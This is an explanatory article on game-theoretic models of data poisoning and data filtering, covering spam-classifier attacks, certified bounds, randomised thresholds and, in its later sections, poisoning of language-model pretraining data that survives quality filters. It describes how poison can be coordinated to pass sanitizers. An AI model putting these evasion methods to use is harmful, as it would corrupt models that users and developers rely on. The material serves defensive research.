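# Game-theoretic models of data poisoning and data sanitization

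## What are data poisoning and data filtering, and why model them as a game?

Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to a training set to damage or steer the resulting model. The usual defense is a filter, also called a sanitizer, which removes suspicious examples before training. Both matter wherever a model learns from data that strangers supply, such as product reviews, insurance claims or users' mail. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that in many such systems, an attacker needs only a user account to add data.

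The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes game theory as the mathematics of situations in which one agent's best action depends on what it expects others to do. Poisoning and filtering fit this description because where an attacker should put the poison depends on what the filter removes, and how strict the filter should be depends on where the poison is. Testing a filter against one known attack therefore reveals little about how well it will work once attackers adapt to it.

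### A poisoned spam classifier

The standard example is email. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular program that learns to sort mail into spam, legitimate mail and "unsure". People usually call such a program a spam filter, but "classifier" is clearer here because the program is the model under attack and "filter" means a rule that cleans training data. In the paper's scenario, an organisation pools everyone's incoming mail and retrains SpamBayes on it, perhaps weekly. The attacker can send mail to the organisation like anyone else.

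Nelson and colleagues let this attacker write the body of a message but not its header, and every attack message entered the training set correctly labelled as spam. The attack worked despite these limits. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail, so spam full of ordinary words raises the spam scores of those words, and the retrained classifier starts to discard legitimate messages. With 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000, roughly 1%, most users would have gained nothing from using SpamBayes. The 1% figure somewhat understates the attack's size because the messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail together. A filter could look for unusually long messages.

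The same researchers also tried to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. A well-informed attacker kept the target out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time. The two experiments illustrate a distinction made throughout the literature between indiscriminate attacks, which raise the model's overall error, and targeted attacks, which aim at chosen inputs and may leave everything else alone. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, treat this difference as a spectrum and separate it from the kind of mistake the attacker wants. Blocking good mail is an attack on availability, while letting bad mail through is an attack on integrity. According to an OECD summary, the 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, keeps both terms and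 adds attacks on privacy.

Spammers have poisoned real systems too, mostly to get spam past filters. *Spam or ham?*, a study of four months of voting data from a large webmail provider, describes spammers who used compromised accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages. In 2010 Virus Bulletin reported a similar case at Hotmail, where a bulk mailer had apparently created accounts to move its messages out of the junk folder.

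### How a filter works

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, give a definition that covers most filters. Write each training example as a pair (x, y), where x is a list of numbers describing it (word counts, say) and y is its label. The filter needs a score function s(x, y), which returns a number for how suspicious the example looks, and a threshold τ. It removes every example that scores τ or more. The examples that would get through, whether or not anyone has submitted them, form the feasible set:

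F = {(x, y) : s(x, y) < τ}

The simplest score is an example's distance from the centre of its own class, s(x, y) = ‖x − μ(y)‖. The filter averages all the examples labelled spam to get one centre, μ(spam), and all the examples labelled legitimate to get the other. The feasible set is then a ball around each centre, and the model trains only on the examples inside. Defenders usually set the threshold by the share of data they are willing to discard, such as the farthest 5% of each class. This can be confusing because a stricter filter has a smaller radius but discards a larger percentage of the data.

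Other filters differ only in the score. Some measure how badly a provisional model fits each example, and others measure how far an example lies from its nearest neighbours. As Koh and colleagues explain, all of them are based on the idea that poison which closely resembles clean data will hardly change the model, so an attacker has to make it different, and the filter removes what is different. Even the simple version has a weakness, because the defender computes the centres from data that already contains the poison, and enough poison can drag a centre, and the ball with it, towards the attacker's examples.

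### Two kinds of loss

The defender faces a trade-off in choosing the threshold. A loose filter leaves a large ball, so the attacker can put poison far from the centre, where each example has a stronger effect on the model. Tightening the filter weakens the poison by forcing it inwards, but also discards more genuine data, including outliers that are often useful. For example, a classifier that never trains on unusual legitimate mail will handle it badly.

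Ou (2020), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack*, a master's thesis that sets out the game more fully than most papers, writes the defender's total loss as a sum:

L(a, θ) = E(a, θ) + Γ(θ)

Here a is the attacker's placement of the poison, and θ is the filter's threshold. E is the damage done by the poison that survives the filter. Γ is the loss the defender suffers because the filter also removes genuine examples, and the defender suffers this loss even if nobody attacks. Giving the attacker more room to place the poison never lowers E, and tightening the threshold raises Γ.

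Classification error is the natural unit for both terms, but it does not always work. If a classifier already in use retrains on new data as it arrives, a filter that rejected all the new data would leave accuracy unchanged. Γ measured as error would then be zero, even though the retraining would be pointless. For such cases, Ou suggests counting the genuine examples lost and converting them to error at a chosen rate, such as 0.2 percentage points for every 1% of genuine data removed. The equilibrium then depends on that rate, which is a judgement about the value of fresh data.

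Not every model includes Γ. To bound the harm any attacker could do to a given defence, Steinhardt and colleagues assumed that the filter removes little genuine data. This assumption is reasonable for a moderate threshold, but it doesn't help in deciding how tight the threshold should be, because without a penalty for removing genuine data, the defender has no reason to stop tightening it.

### When is the game zero-sum?

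In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. Poisoning is nearly zero-sum when the attacker wants to sabotage the model indiscriminately. Koh and colleagues model poisoning as a zero-sum game over test error, which the attacker tries to raise and the defender tries to lower.

The clean-data cost fits a strictly zero-sum game less obviously, because the attacker would have to benefit when the filter discards genuine data. Ou assumes that the attacker does, reasoning that a model with less genuine data relies more on whatever poison survives. This assumption does not change the attacker's best reply to any given threshold, because Γ depends only on the threshold, which the attacker does not control. Even without the assumption, the game is strategically zero-sum. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that most of the convenient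 properties of zero-sum games still hold for this wider class.

The zero-sum assumption is less plausible still when the two sides value the damage differently. A contractor who wants one rival bid to vanish gains nothing if the classifier also gets worse at everything else, and may well prefer that it doesn't, since users who notice the failures may switch it off. Ou concedes that the game may not be zero-sum if the defender has to guess the attacker's goal, and the thesis does not cover that case. Expenses can also make the game non-zero-sum. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) includes an expense for attacking in one player's payoff and an expense for defending in the other's. When the expense of attacking exceeds the most the attacker can gain, neither player acts at equilibrium.

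### Best responses and equilibria

A toy version of the game, with invented numbers, introduces the vocabulary. The defender picks a loose or a tight filter. Even without poison, the loose filter adds 1 percentage point of error and the tight filter adds 4. The attacker places the poison far from the class centre or close to it. Far poison adds 10 points of error but passes only the loose filter. Close poison adds 4 points and passes both filters. The defender's total loss, which is also the attacker's gain, is as follows.

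| | Poison far out | Poison close in |
|---|---|---|
| Loose filter | 11 | 5 |
| Tight filter | 4 | 8 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives them the best result against the other player's choice. If the filter is loose, the attacker's best response is to place the poison far out, for a gain of 11. The defender's best response to far poison is the tight filter, which cuts the loss to 4. Against a tight filter, the attacker does best by moving the poison close in, for a gain of 8. The defender then does better to loosen the filter, which cuts the loss to 5, and the attacker moves the poison far out again. So far, each player has used a fixed strategy (also called a pure strategy), which is a single choice made with certainty. No pair of fixed strategies in this table is stable, because in every cell one player could do better by switching.

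A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's choices, from which the player draws one at random. Suppose the defender uses the loose filter with probability 0.4 and the tight one with probability 0.6. The attacker then gains an average of 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.8 from far poison and 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8 from close poison, and so has no reason to prefer either. If the attacker places poison far out with probability 0.3 and close in with probability 0.7, the defender's expected loss is 6.8 with either filter. This pair of mixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The expected loss of 6.8 is called the value of the game.

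In the usual Nash equilibrium model, the players choose without seeing each other's choices. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits first, and the other (the follower) sees the commitment and responds.

### Who moves first?

Suppose the defender moves first, choosing a fixed filter that the attacker can see. In the toy game, the defender should choose the tight filter and accept a loss of 8, because the attacker would respond to the loose one with far poison, causing a loss of 11. Barreno and colleagues use the same order in their formal game, where the defender picks a learning procedure and then the attacker picks a way of manipulating the training data. Some systems impose this order by design. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) studies a data collector whose acceptance threshold is stored in a public smart contract, a program on a blockchain that anyone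 can inspect, so the adversary knows the exact threshold before generating any data.

Reversing the order helps the defender. If the attacker commits to a fixed placement that the defender can see, the attacker will choose close poison, the defender will respond with the loose filter, and the loss is only 5. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes classical data poisoning as this kind of game, a Stackelberg game in which the attacker commits to a poisoned data set and the defender then fits the best model to it. If neither side sees the other's choice, the value of the toy game is 6.8, as calculated earlier.

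Researchers disagree about whether the attacker or the defender should move first in a model of poisoning. The attacker acts first in time, since the poison has to be in the data set before the filter can examine it. But the order of moves in a game-theoretic model depends on who knows what, and an attacker who knows the filtering rule in advance can respond to it before it runs. Steinhardt and colleagues describe a sequence in which the attacker adds poison and the defender then trains, but they also assume the attacker knows the defender's entire algorithm, so the choice of filter is in effect the first move. They justify this assumption by arguing that relying on secrecy is poor security practice and that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details. Spammers can learn about a classifier even more easily, by sending a few test messages and seeing which ones it stops, as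 Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi observe in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*.

Ou takes the opposite view and treats the choices as simultaneous, arguing that the defender cannot work out the attacker's plan from a data set that may or may not contain poison, and that the attacker cannot foresee the threshold. The first claim seems a bit strong, because a defender who finds an unusual number of examples just inside last month's threshold has some evidence of the attacker's plan, though perhaps not enough to act on. The second is plausible if the defender changes the threshold often or draws it at random, but much less so if the threshold is the default setting of published software. Korzhyk and colleagues meet the same problem in physical security, where airport police may not know whether an attacker has watched their patrols. Surveillance costs money, some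 security measures are hard to observe, and an attacker may act without watching first.

The order matters less if the leader can commit to a mix. An attacker who knows that the defender uses the loose filter 40% of the time, but does not know today's draw, still gains only 6.8. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the Nash and Stackelberg solutions always agree in finite two-player zero-sum games, a consequence of the minimax theorem. The solutions can differ if the leader can only make fixed commitments. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares the two kinds of game for attacks on finished models. With fixed commitments, the attacker never does worse for seeing the defender's choice, but does not always do better. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, the game had an equilibrium in fixed strategies, and the attack reduced the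 model's accuracy by 29.47 percentage points in both versions.

In games that aren't zero-sum, moving first can even be an advantage. Korzhyk and colleagues give a two-by-two example in which the row player earns 1 at the only Nash equilibrium but 2.5 by publicly committing to play each action with equal probability, because the commitment changes the other player's best response. A defender who is unsure whether the game is zero-sum therefore has a second reason to care who moves first.

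### Early history

Long before anyone built filters to remove malicious data, theorists asked how much of it a learner could tolerate. Barreno and colleagues recount a 1993 result by Kearns and Li that an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from reaching an error rate of ε once β is at least ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 5%, that threshold is slightly under 5% of the data.

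Sanitizing the training set as a separate step came out of network security. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) worked with anomaly sensors, programs that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the sensor learns to treat that attack as normal. The group had proposed a cleaning phase in an earlier paper, *Data Sanitization*, and now tested it at length. They split about 500 hours of traffic into slices of three to five hours and trained a small model on each slice. Every model then voted on every packet, and they removed packets with too many "abnormal" votes from the training set, which raised the average detection rate fivefold.

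The method assumes that any particular attack is rare and short-lived, so that it contaminates only a few of the slices. Cretu and colleagues knew that a persistent attack would break this assumption, and they proposed that different sites share their models of abnormal traffic to catch what one site alone would miss. But they did not ask what an attacker who knew about the voting would do. In the same year, Nelson and colleagues also acknowledged that their attacks could be adjusted to evade detection, but they chose not to pursue "this arms race".

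Game theory had meanwhile entered the field through work on a different problem, spammers who disguise their messages to get past a trained classifier. Zhou and colleagues trace this work to a 2004 paper by Dalvi and others, in which a classifier and an adversary each make one move. Liu and Chawla's 2009 workshop paper, *A game theoretical model for adversarial learning*, modelled the contest as a Stackelberg game. In their follow-up the next year, as Zhou and colleagues summarise it, the adversary moves first, the classifier responds, and solving the game requires only the adversary's payoffs. Ou credits the 2009 paper as the first game-theoretic study of poisoning and calls its game zero-sum, but this description does not fit the paper well. Its model has a spammer who alters messages and a data miner who responds, but no sanitizer.

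The two lines of research met when Steinhardt and colleagues, and later Koh and colleagues, added a filter to the poisoning game. In both papers, the filter is a fixed strategy that the attacker knows. Ou objected that this made the defence too easy to evade, and let the defender choose the filter's threshold and randomise that choice.

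## How much harm can a poisoner do when the filter is fixed and known?

In the toy game, a defender who had to commit to one visible filter chose the tight one and lost 8 percentage points. Finding that loss required comparing only two placements of the poison. A real filter lets through an endless variety of examples, which an attacker can combine in any way, so testing attacks one by one cannot establish the worst case. For a given filter and clean data set, Steinhardt and colleagues computed a loss that no attack can exceed if their assumptions hold. The same calculation also produces an attack that often comes close to that limit.

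### The worst-case loss

The game begins with n clean training examples, D_c. The attacker sees them, knows the filter and the training method, and adds a set D_p of εn poison examples. If ε = 0.3, called "30% poison", the attacker adds 30 examples for every 100 clean ones, so poison makes up about 23% of the combined set. The filter removes everything outside its feasible set F, and the defender fits a model to the rest. From here on, θ stands for the model's parameters, as in the original papers, not the filter's threshold. The loss of model θ on one example is ℓ(θ; x, y), and L(θ; S) is the sum of these losses over a set S.

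The attacker wants the defender's model to have a high loss on fresh, clean test data. This loss is awkward to compute because the poison affects it only through the trained model, so evaluating each candidate poison set requires solving a new training problem. Steinhardt and colleagues took three steps to replace the test loss with a quantity that is easier to compute.

1. They used the average loss on the clean training data in place of the test loss. The two are close if the data set is large and the defender keeps the model's parameters small enough to prevent overfitting.
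2. They added the loss on the poison. A loss is never negative, so the total can only go up, and an upper bound on the new total is still an upper bound on the old one.
3. They let the defender train on all the clean data, including the examples that the filter would have discarded. This matters little unless the filter is strict enough to remove important examples.

Adding the poison's loss is always legitimate, though it makes the bound loose if the model does not fit the poison well. The other two steps are approximations, and the bound can fail if either is badly off. The result is

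M = max over D_p ⊆ F of [ min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p) ]

The attacker picks the poison from the feasible set, and the defender then picks the parameters that best fit the clean and poisoned data together. M is an approximate upper bound on the test loss that any attacker can cause.

### Swapping the maximum and the minimum

M is still hard to compute, since the attacker has to search over whole data sets. The next move is to reverse the order. Suppose the learner has to announce θ first, and the attacker chooses the poison afterwards. The extra information cannot hurt the attacker, so the loss in the reversed game is at least M:

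M ≤ min over θ of U(θ), where U(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε · max over (x, y) ∈ F of ℓ(θ; x, y)

The problem is much simpler once θ is fixed, because each poison example then adds its own loss to the total, whatever the others are. An optimal attack is therefore to find the example in the feasible set with the highest loss and repeat it εn times. U(θ) is at least M for every θ, so any model gives a valid upper bound on M, although most of these bounds are too loose to be useful.

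When the loss is convex in θ and the data set is large, swapping the order of play barely changes the value of the game. Convexity means that the average of two models never has a higher loss than the average of their two losses, so the learner gains nothing by picking a model at random. The attacker may well need a mix, but a poison set with hundreds of examples is already a mix, because the attacker can divide it among several places in any proportion.

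In an invented example with one parameter, θ lies between −1 and 1 and the clean loss is θ², so the best model is θ = 0. The filter lets through only two examples, A with loss 1 − θ and B with loss 1 + θ, and ε is 0.3. Then U(θ) = θ² + 0.3(1 + |θ|), which is smallest at θ = 0, so the bound is 0.3. If the attacker puts all the poison on A, the learner moves to θ = 0.15 and the total loss is 0.2775, slightly below the bound. If the attacker splits the poison evenly between A and B, their effects cancel, the learner stays at θ = 0, and the total loss equals the bound of 0.3.

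But the even split does no harm. The model stays at θ = 0 with a clean loss of 0, and the whole 0.3 is loss on the poison itself. Putting all the poison on A gives a lower total loss but raises the clean loss to 0.0225. So the attack that maximises the total loss is not always the most harmful one, which caused trouble for later attacks built on the same formula.

### A bound and an attack from the same procedure

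To minimise U(θ), Steinhardt and colleagues used a method from online learning, the study of learners who face a sequence of losses set by an opponent. In each round, the procedure finds the feasible example with the highest loss under the current model, then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the combined loss. The lowest value of U(θ) reached over εn rounds, written U*, is an upper bound on M. The examples found in those rounds form a poison set, and the loss of a model trained on that set is a lower bound on M because this attack achieves it.

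How far apart can the bounds be? The answer depends on the learner's regret, which is its total loss over all the rounds minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best in hindsight. If θ̃ is the model trained on the clean data and the candidate attack, then

U* − (1/n) L(θ̃; D_c ∪ D_p) ≤ Regret(εn) / (εn)

In every round, the opponent picks the worst example for the current model, so the learner's loss in that round is exactly U(θ), and its average loss over the rounds is at least U*. The best single model in hindsight is θ̃, the one trained on the full poisoned set. The gap between U* and the loss of θ̃ on that set is therefore at most the learner's average regret. With a suitable step size, average regret over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so using four times as many poison examples halves the bound on the gap. In some cases, average regret shrinks faster.

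The guarantee applies to M, not test error, and requires a convex loss. With a neural network, an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum that the bound does not account for. The calculation also requires the clean data, which a defender already under attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using the calculation to compare filters at the design stage.

### The bound does not choose the filter

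These formulas minimise over the model's parameters and keep the filter F fixed, so they measure how a particular filter would fare and don't search for the best one. Choosing the threshold with the lowest U* would not help, because this bound leaves out Γ, the harm from removing clean data, and so is always lowest for the strictest filter. Even with Γ included, the search would find only the best fixed filter, which loses 8 points in the toy game, while the best mix of filters loses 6.8.

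### Results with a filter that cannot be poisoned

The experiments used four data sets that later papers often reused. MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens, Dogfish has 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, Enron has 4,137 emails, and IMDB has 25,000 reviews labelled by sentiment. The model was a support vector machine that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Its usual loss, the hinge loss, is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so an upper bound on the average loss is also an upper bound on the error rate.

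The filter combined two tests. The sphere test is the distance-from-centre rule already described. The slab test measures distance only along the line between the two class centres, on the reasoning that this is the direction that separates the classes. The first experiments used an "oracle" filter that knew the true centres, so poison could not shift the centres it used. No real defender has such a filter, but an attack that beats it is likely to beat a practical version too.

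With the oracle filter in place, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried on the two image data sets pushed the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. The certified upper bounds were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. Earlier attacks had succeeded on both data sets, but against models with no filter. Steinhardt and colleagues did not require the brightness of poisoned pixels to stay within the valid range. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, criticise some earlier evaluations, including this one, for generating invalid poison. On the image data, this extra freedom should have made the attacks stronger, so the low error rates are still informative.

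On IMDB, by contrast, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even with the oracle filter in place. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the number of features, since IMDB has 89,527 distinct words and most are irrelevant to whether a review is favourable. Each irrelevant word enlarges the feasible set without moving the classes further apart. For the text data, there was also a wide gap between the upper bound and the best attack. Word counts must be whole numbers, but this constraint was applied only to the attack and not to the bound, so the true worst case could be much higher than 23%.

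Suya and colleagues later supported this explanation by deriving the exact optimal attack for a simple case with bell-shaped data, and upper bounds for more general data. They found that linear classifiers resist poisoning when the classes lie far apart, when each class has little spread, and when the set of permitted poison is small along the direction that the classifier uses. In their experiments with 3% poison and no filter, the best known attacks raised the error by less than 4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7, about 9 on Dogfish and more than 30 on Enron. Some of the apparent success of filters on MNIST-1-7 is therefore due to the data set being easy. A filter helps by shrinking the permitted set, but it can do little about overlap between the classes.

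### When the filter learns from poisoned data

An ordinary defender has to estimate the class centres from data that includes the poison. Steinhardt and colleagues repeated the image experiments with a filter that used centres estimated this way. At 30% poison, the error rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The filter, threshold rule and data were otherwise the same as in the earlier experiments, where the error stayed at 4% or less.

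The slab test was the weak point because it depends on the line between the two estimated centres. Enough poison shifts a centre, which tilts the line and the slab with it, and examples far outside the original feasible set then pass. The sphere test was not affected by this tilt, but it was too permissive to stop the attack on its own.

With a fitted filter, the defender commits only to a rule for computing the feasible set, not to the set itself as with an oracle, so the attacker's data help determine what passes. One poison example can cause the filter to accept another, so finding a single worst example is no longer enough. The duality argument also fails, because two poison sets may each pass the filter they produce while their average does not. The upper and lower bounds are therefore no longer guaranteed to meet.

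How much the filter's shift matters depends on the amount of poison. At 5% or less, MNIST-1-7 was still safe with the fitted filter. Koh and colleagues, who limited the attacker to 3%, found that the centres barely moved. On Enron, an attack that accounted for the shift did only a few percentage points better than one that treated the filter as fixed. When they tried 30% on MNIST-1-7, accounting for the shift raised the damage from 1.1 to 7.5 points, still far below the 39 points that Steinhardt and colleagues reached with an optimisation method designed for this filter. Koh and colleagues considered 30% unrealistic for most attackers, which is probably right for a large email service but less obviously right for a small data set that anyone can add to.

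The obvious remedy is to fit the filter to examples that someone has checked. Koh and colleagues point out that a defender with plenty of trusted data could train on that alone and not worry about poison, so the approach is only interesting if a small trusted set is enough. They left that question open. The approach also gives the attacker a new target, the trusted set.

Newer defences differ widely in how much trusted data they need. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes its own cleaning method, lists some that assume 100 verified examples, others that assume 1,000, and De-Pois, which by default uses 20% of the training data. The accuracy of De-Pois falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks towards 0.5%. Working without any trusted examples is harder still. *SAGE* cites tests of five methods for picking out clean images this way, and several did worse than random selection under at least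 one attack.

### One attack against five filters

Koh and colleagues asked whether a wider choice of filters would do better. They tested five, each set to discard 5% of the training data in each class:

- distance from the class centre
- distance along the line between the two centres (the slab test)
- loss under a model first trained on all the data, poison included
- distance from the low-dimensional space that contains most of the data's variation
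- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour

Attacks from earlier papers, designed without filters in mind, failed against these defences. With 3% poison, attacks designed to pass the defences raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. On Dogfish it rose from 1% to 8%, and on MNIST-1-7 it hardly changed, in line with the certified bounds. A rough comparison with the undefended results of Suya and colleagues, whose set-up was different, suggests that filtering reduced the harm on Enron by perhaps a third.

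The five filters failed for two reasons. Some assess an example by the examples around it. These work well against accidental errors, which are scattered, but an attacker can coordinate the poison so that no example looks isolated. Koh and colleagues proved that this coordination need not weaken the attack. For common linear classifiers and a fixed filter whose feasible set has no dents or holes within each class, an attacker can achieve as much with copies of only two poison examples as with many different ones. Filters based on class centres are harder to fool in this way, but 3% poison hardly moves those centres, so the attacker can predict the filters' boundaries and stay inside them.

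Against the loss filter, the original attack of Steinhardt and colleagues has the same defect as in the one-parameter example. It looks for poison with a high loss, but some of that poison is so hard to fit that the model ignores it and the filter removes it. Even with some improvements, this attack raised the error on Enron to only 10%. A version that favoured poison the damaged model would fit well raised it to almost 24%.

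Poison making up 3% of the data can add 21 percentage points of error because the convex loss has no upper limit, which lets a few extreme examples outweigh many ordinary ones. Koh and colleagues note that a learner who could directly minimise the number of mistakes would be much safer. Poison making up a share ε of the data could then add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error on the training set, or about 3.1 points for a share of 3%. But finding the model with the fewest mistakes, even approximately, is computationally hard.

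### Why drawing a detector at random helps little

The results on the five filters show that a defender can gain little by drawing one of several filters at random for each training run so that the attacker can't know which will be used. Koh and colleagues built a single poison set to get past all five, tested it against each filter separately, and scored the attack by its result against the filter that limited it most. The 24% on Enron is therefore roughly what the attacker gets whichever filter the defender draws.

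The general rule is simple. Write L(a, j) for the defender's loss when the attacker plays a and the defender uses filter j. If the defender draws filter j with probability p_j, the expected loss is

Σ p_j L(a, j) ≥ min over j of L(a, j)

since an average is never below its smallest term. An attack that does at least 24% against every filter does at least 24% against every mix of them. The most that mixing can gain is the distance between two numbers: the loss from the best fixed filter when the attacker adapts to it, and the loss from the best single attack when the defender adapts to that. In the toy game these are 8 and 5, which leaves room for a gain of at most 3 points, and the best mix achieves 1.2.

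A defender seems to have little to gain by choosing at random among the five detectors. Removing the neighbour filter and the low-dimensional filter from the set would have left the attacks just as effective. The slab test did constrain them. At 1% poison on Dogfish, an attack that had to pass it reached 5% error, compared with 8% for one that could ignore it. But to get that 3-point reduction, a defender should always apply the slab test and the distance test together rather than pick one at random. Whenever the distance test was left out, nothing would limit how far away the poison could lie, and Koh and colleagues stress that without such a limit an attacker can change the model arbitrarily. Running many filters together also discards more genuine data. Five filters that each remove 5% could remove up to a quarter of it if no two removed the same points.

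Mixing works when any attack that passes every option must be weak. These detectors don't meet that condition. A range of thresholds on a single filter comes closer to meeting it, because poison that passes the strictest threshold must lie close to the centre.

### When the attacker leads and the learner follows

Steinhardt and colleagues made the problem tractable by giving both players the same loss function. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, dropped that simplification, so their game is not zero-sum. It is a Stackelberg game in which the attacker first commits to a poison set and the learner then trains on the clean and poisoned data together. The learner minimises the loss on this combined training set, while the attacker maximises the loss on separate clean data, so poison that the model merely fits badly does not count towards the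 attacker's objective.

They compared this game with two variants on the full ten-digit MNIST data set, with 3% poison and no filter. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Attacker leads | Defender leads | Zero-sum version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.56 | 0.02 |
| Three-layer neural network | 1.50 | 1.06 | −0.03 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 0.47 | −0.42 |

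The zero-sum version did no harm, and the poisoned convolutional network was slightly more accurate than the clean one. The one-parameter example suggests that this is because an attacker can raise the total loss without damaging the model. For neural networks, the training loss in the zero-sum game is therefore poor evidence of either safety or danger.

Committing first helps the attacker in this game, though only by 0.2 to 0.6 points, whereas it hurt the attacker in the toy game. This is because the toy defender sees the attacker's placement and can pick a filter to suit it. The learner in this game can only retrain on everything it has received, and an attacker who moves first can plan for that.

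The damage was modest, and on MNIST accuracy fell by fewer percentage points than the percentage of data that was poisoned. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a larger network, fell by 5.5 points from 95%. Lu and colleagues also tested their MNIST poison against several filters that each removed 3% of the data. Discarding the examples with the largest loss barely helped. Sever, a filter that detects unusual patterns in how examples would change the model's parameters, did best, but on the convolutional network it only reduced the fall from 1.11 to 0.98 points. The attack was not explicitly designed to evade any filter.

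### Attackers who know less

In all the results so far, the attacker has a great deal of information. In Koh and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker saw the clean training set and the test set, and knew exactly how the defender would train. This is a cautious assumption for a defender, but it leaves open how much of the damage depends on the attacker's knowledge.

Koh and colleagues used Enron to test attacks whose assumptions about the learner were wrong. In some runs, the attacker prepared for one level of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the model's parameters small) and the defender used another. In others, the defender stopped training after one pass through the data or used a different loss function. The attacks generally stayed effective. With a tenth of the expected regularisation, the strongest of the three attacks still produced 22% error against the distance filter,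 although the weakest fell below 10%. Stronger regularisation made the distance filter's results worse, because the model fitted the clean data less well once poison was present.

The loss filter was the exception, as it cut the damage significantly when the attacker had the wrong training procedure or loss function. Its feasible set depends on the model that the defender trains, so an attacker who misjudges the model also misjudges the set's boundary. The boundaries for the distance and slab filters depend only on the data, which the attacker in these tests still knew in full. The experiment therefore covers ignorance of the learner, but not an attacker who has not seen the training set.

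Lu and colleagues found that the harm also depends on which substitute model the attacker uses to prepare the poison. Poison prepared against logistic regression lowered the accuracy of the two neural networks by less than 0.3 points. Poison prepared against the convolutional network harmed each of the three models about as much as poison made for that model, and slightly more in the case of logistic regression.

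A more recent experiment removes knowledge of the filter itself. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied models that predict a number, such as a house price or a loan's interest rate. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. Since there is no known boundary to stay inside, the attacker balances damage against a general estimate of the risk of detection:

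maximise α · (damage) − (1 − α) · (detection risk)

At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at α = 0.1 almost only about staying hidden. Attacks with a lower α did less harm to an undefended model but got past the defences, which included Sever and TRIM, a method that keeps the subset of the data that the model fits best. At α = 0.1, most of the defences left the model worse off than no defence.

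In Ou's terms, such a filter does not reduce E, the damage from surviving poison, and adds the clean-data cost Γ. In an artificial example in the paper, TRIM rejects several genuine points and none of the poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that stealthy poisoning is practical when data come from many identical sensors, because an attacker who can compromise one can compromise more with little extra effort, and the number of poisoned examples makes up for the weakness of each. Their defence, BayesClean, judges points by how uncertain the model is about its prediction. It improved on the older methods when the poison was both stealthy and plentiful.

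### Filters for newer models

The linear classifiers studied in 2017 and 2018 are now mostly of historical interest, but the contest between poisoner and filter has carried over to larger models. According to *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for data that pair several types of input, poison is hard to detect mainly because an attacker can suppress whichever feature the detector relies on and keep the harmful effect. The paper proposes looking for features that the attacker cannot suppress without weakening the attack. This is the right aim in game-theoretic terms, because a filter protects the model only if getting past it forces the attacker to do less harm.

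Language model developers filter web text for quality before training on it. These filters weren't designed to stop poisoning, but they may remove planted material anyway. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces HalfLife, a method for measuring how much content injected into web pages survives crawling, text extraction and filtering. The filter in this setting is fixed and often public, but its developers had ordinary bad writing in mind when they chose how much clean data it could remove.

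*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest case for any filter, a poisoning attack on language models that survived all 11 data-level defences tested, even when the defender knew exactly how the attack worked. Knowing the attacker's move normally lets a defender choose a good reply, such as the loose filter against close poison in the toy game. But if no available filter separates the poison from genuine data, every filter leaves the defender with nearly the same loss, so neither the order of play nor randomising the threshold matters. The paper recommends adding checks on the trained model, which sometimes detected that an attack had taken place.

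## Why should a filter's threshold be random, and how is the best mix found?

A random threshold can work even though a random choice among five detectors failed, because the thresholds on a single filter are nested. Only weak poison, close to the centre, passes all of them, so an attacker who wants to do more harm has to risk the filter removing the poison.

### Solving the two-by-two game

The toy game is small enough to solve by hand. Subtracting the loose filter's baseline loss of 1 point from every cell makes it a little simpler and changes nobody's best response. The loss in clean data is then 0 points for the loose filter and 3 for the tight filter, while the damage from far and near poison stays at 10 and 4.

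| | Far poison | Near poison |
|---|---|---|
| Loose filter | 10 | 4 |
| Tight filter | 3 | 7 |

As before, the best fixed filter is the tight one, which now loses at most 7, and no pair of fixed strategies is stable.

Now let the defender play loose with probability p. The expected loss is

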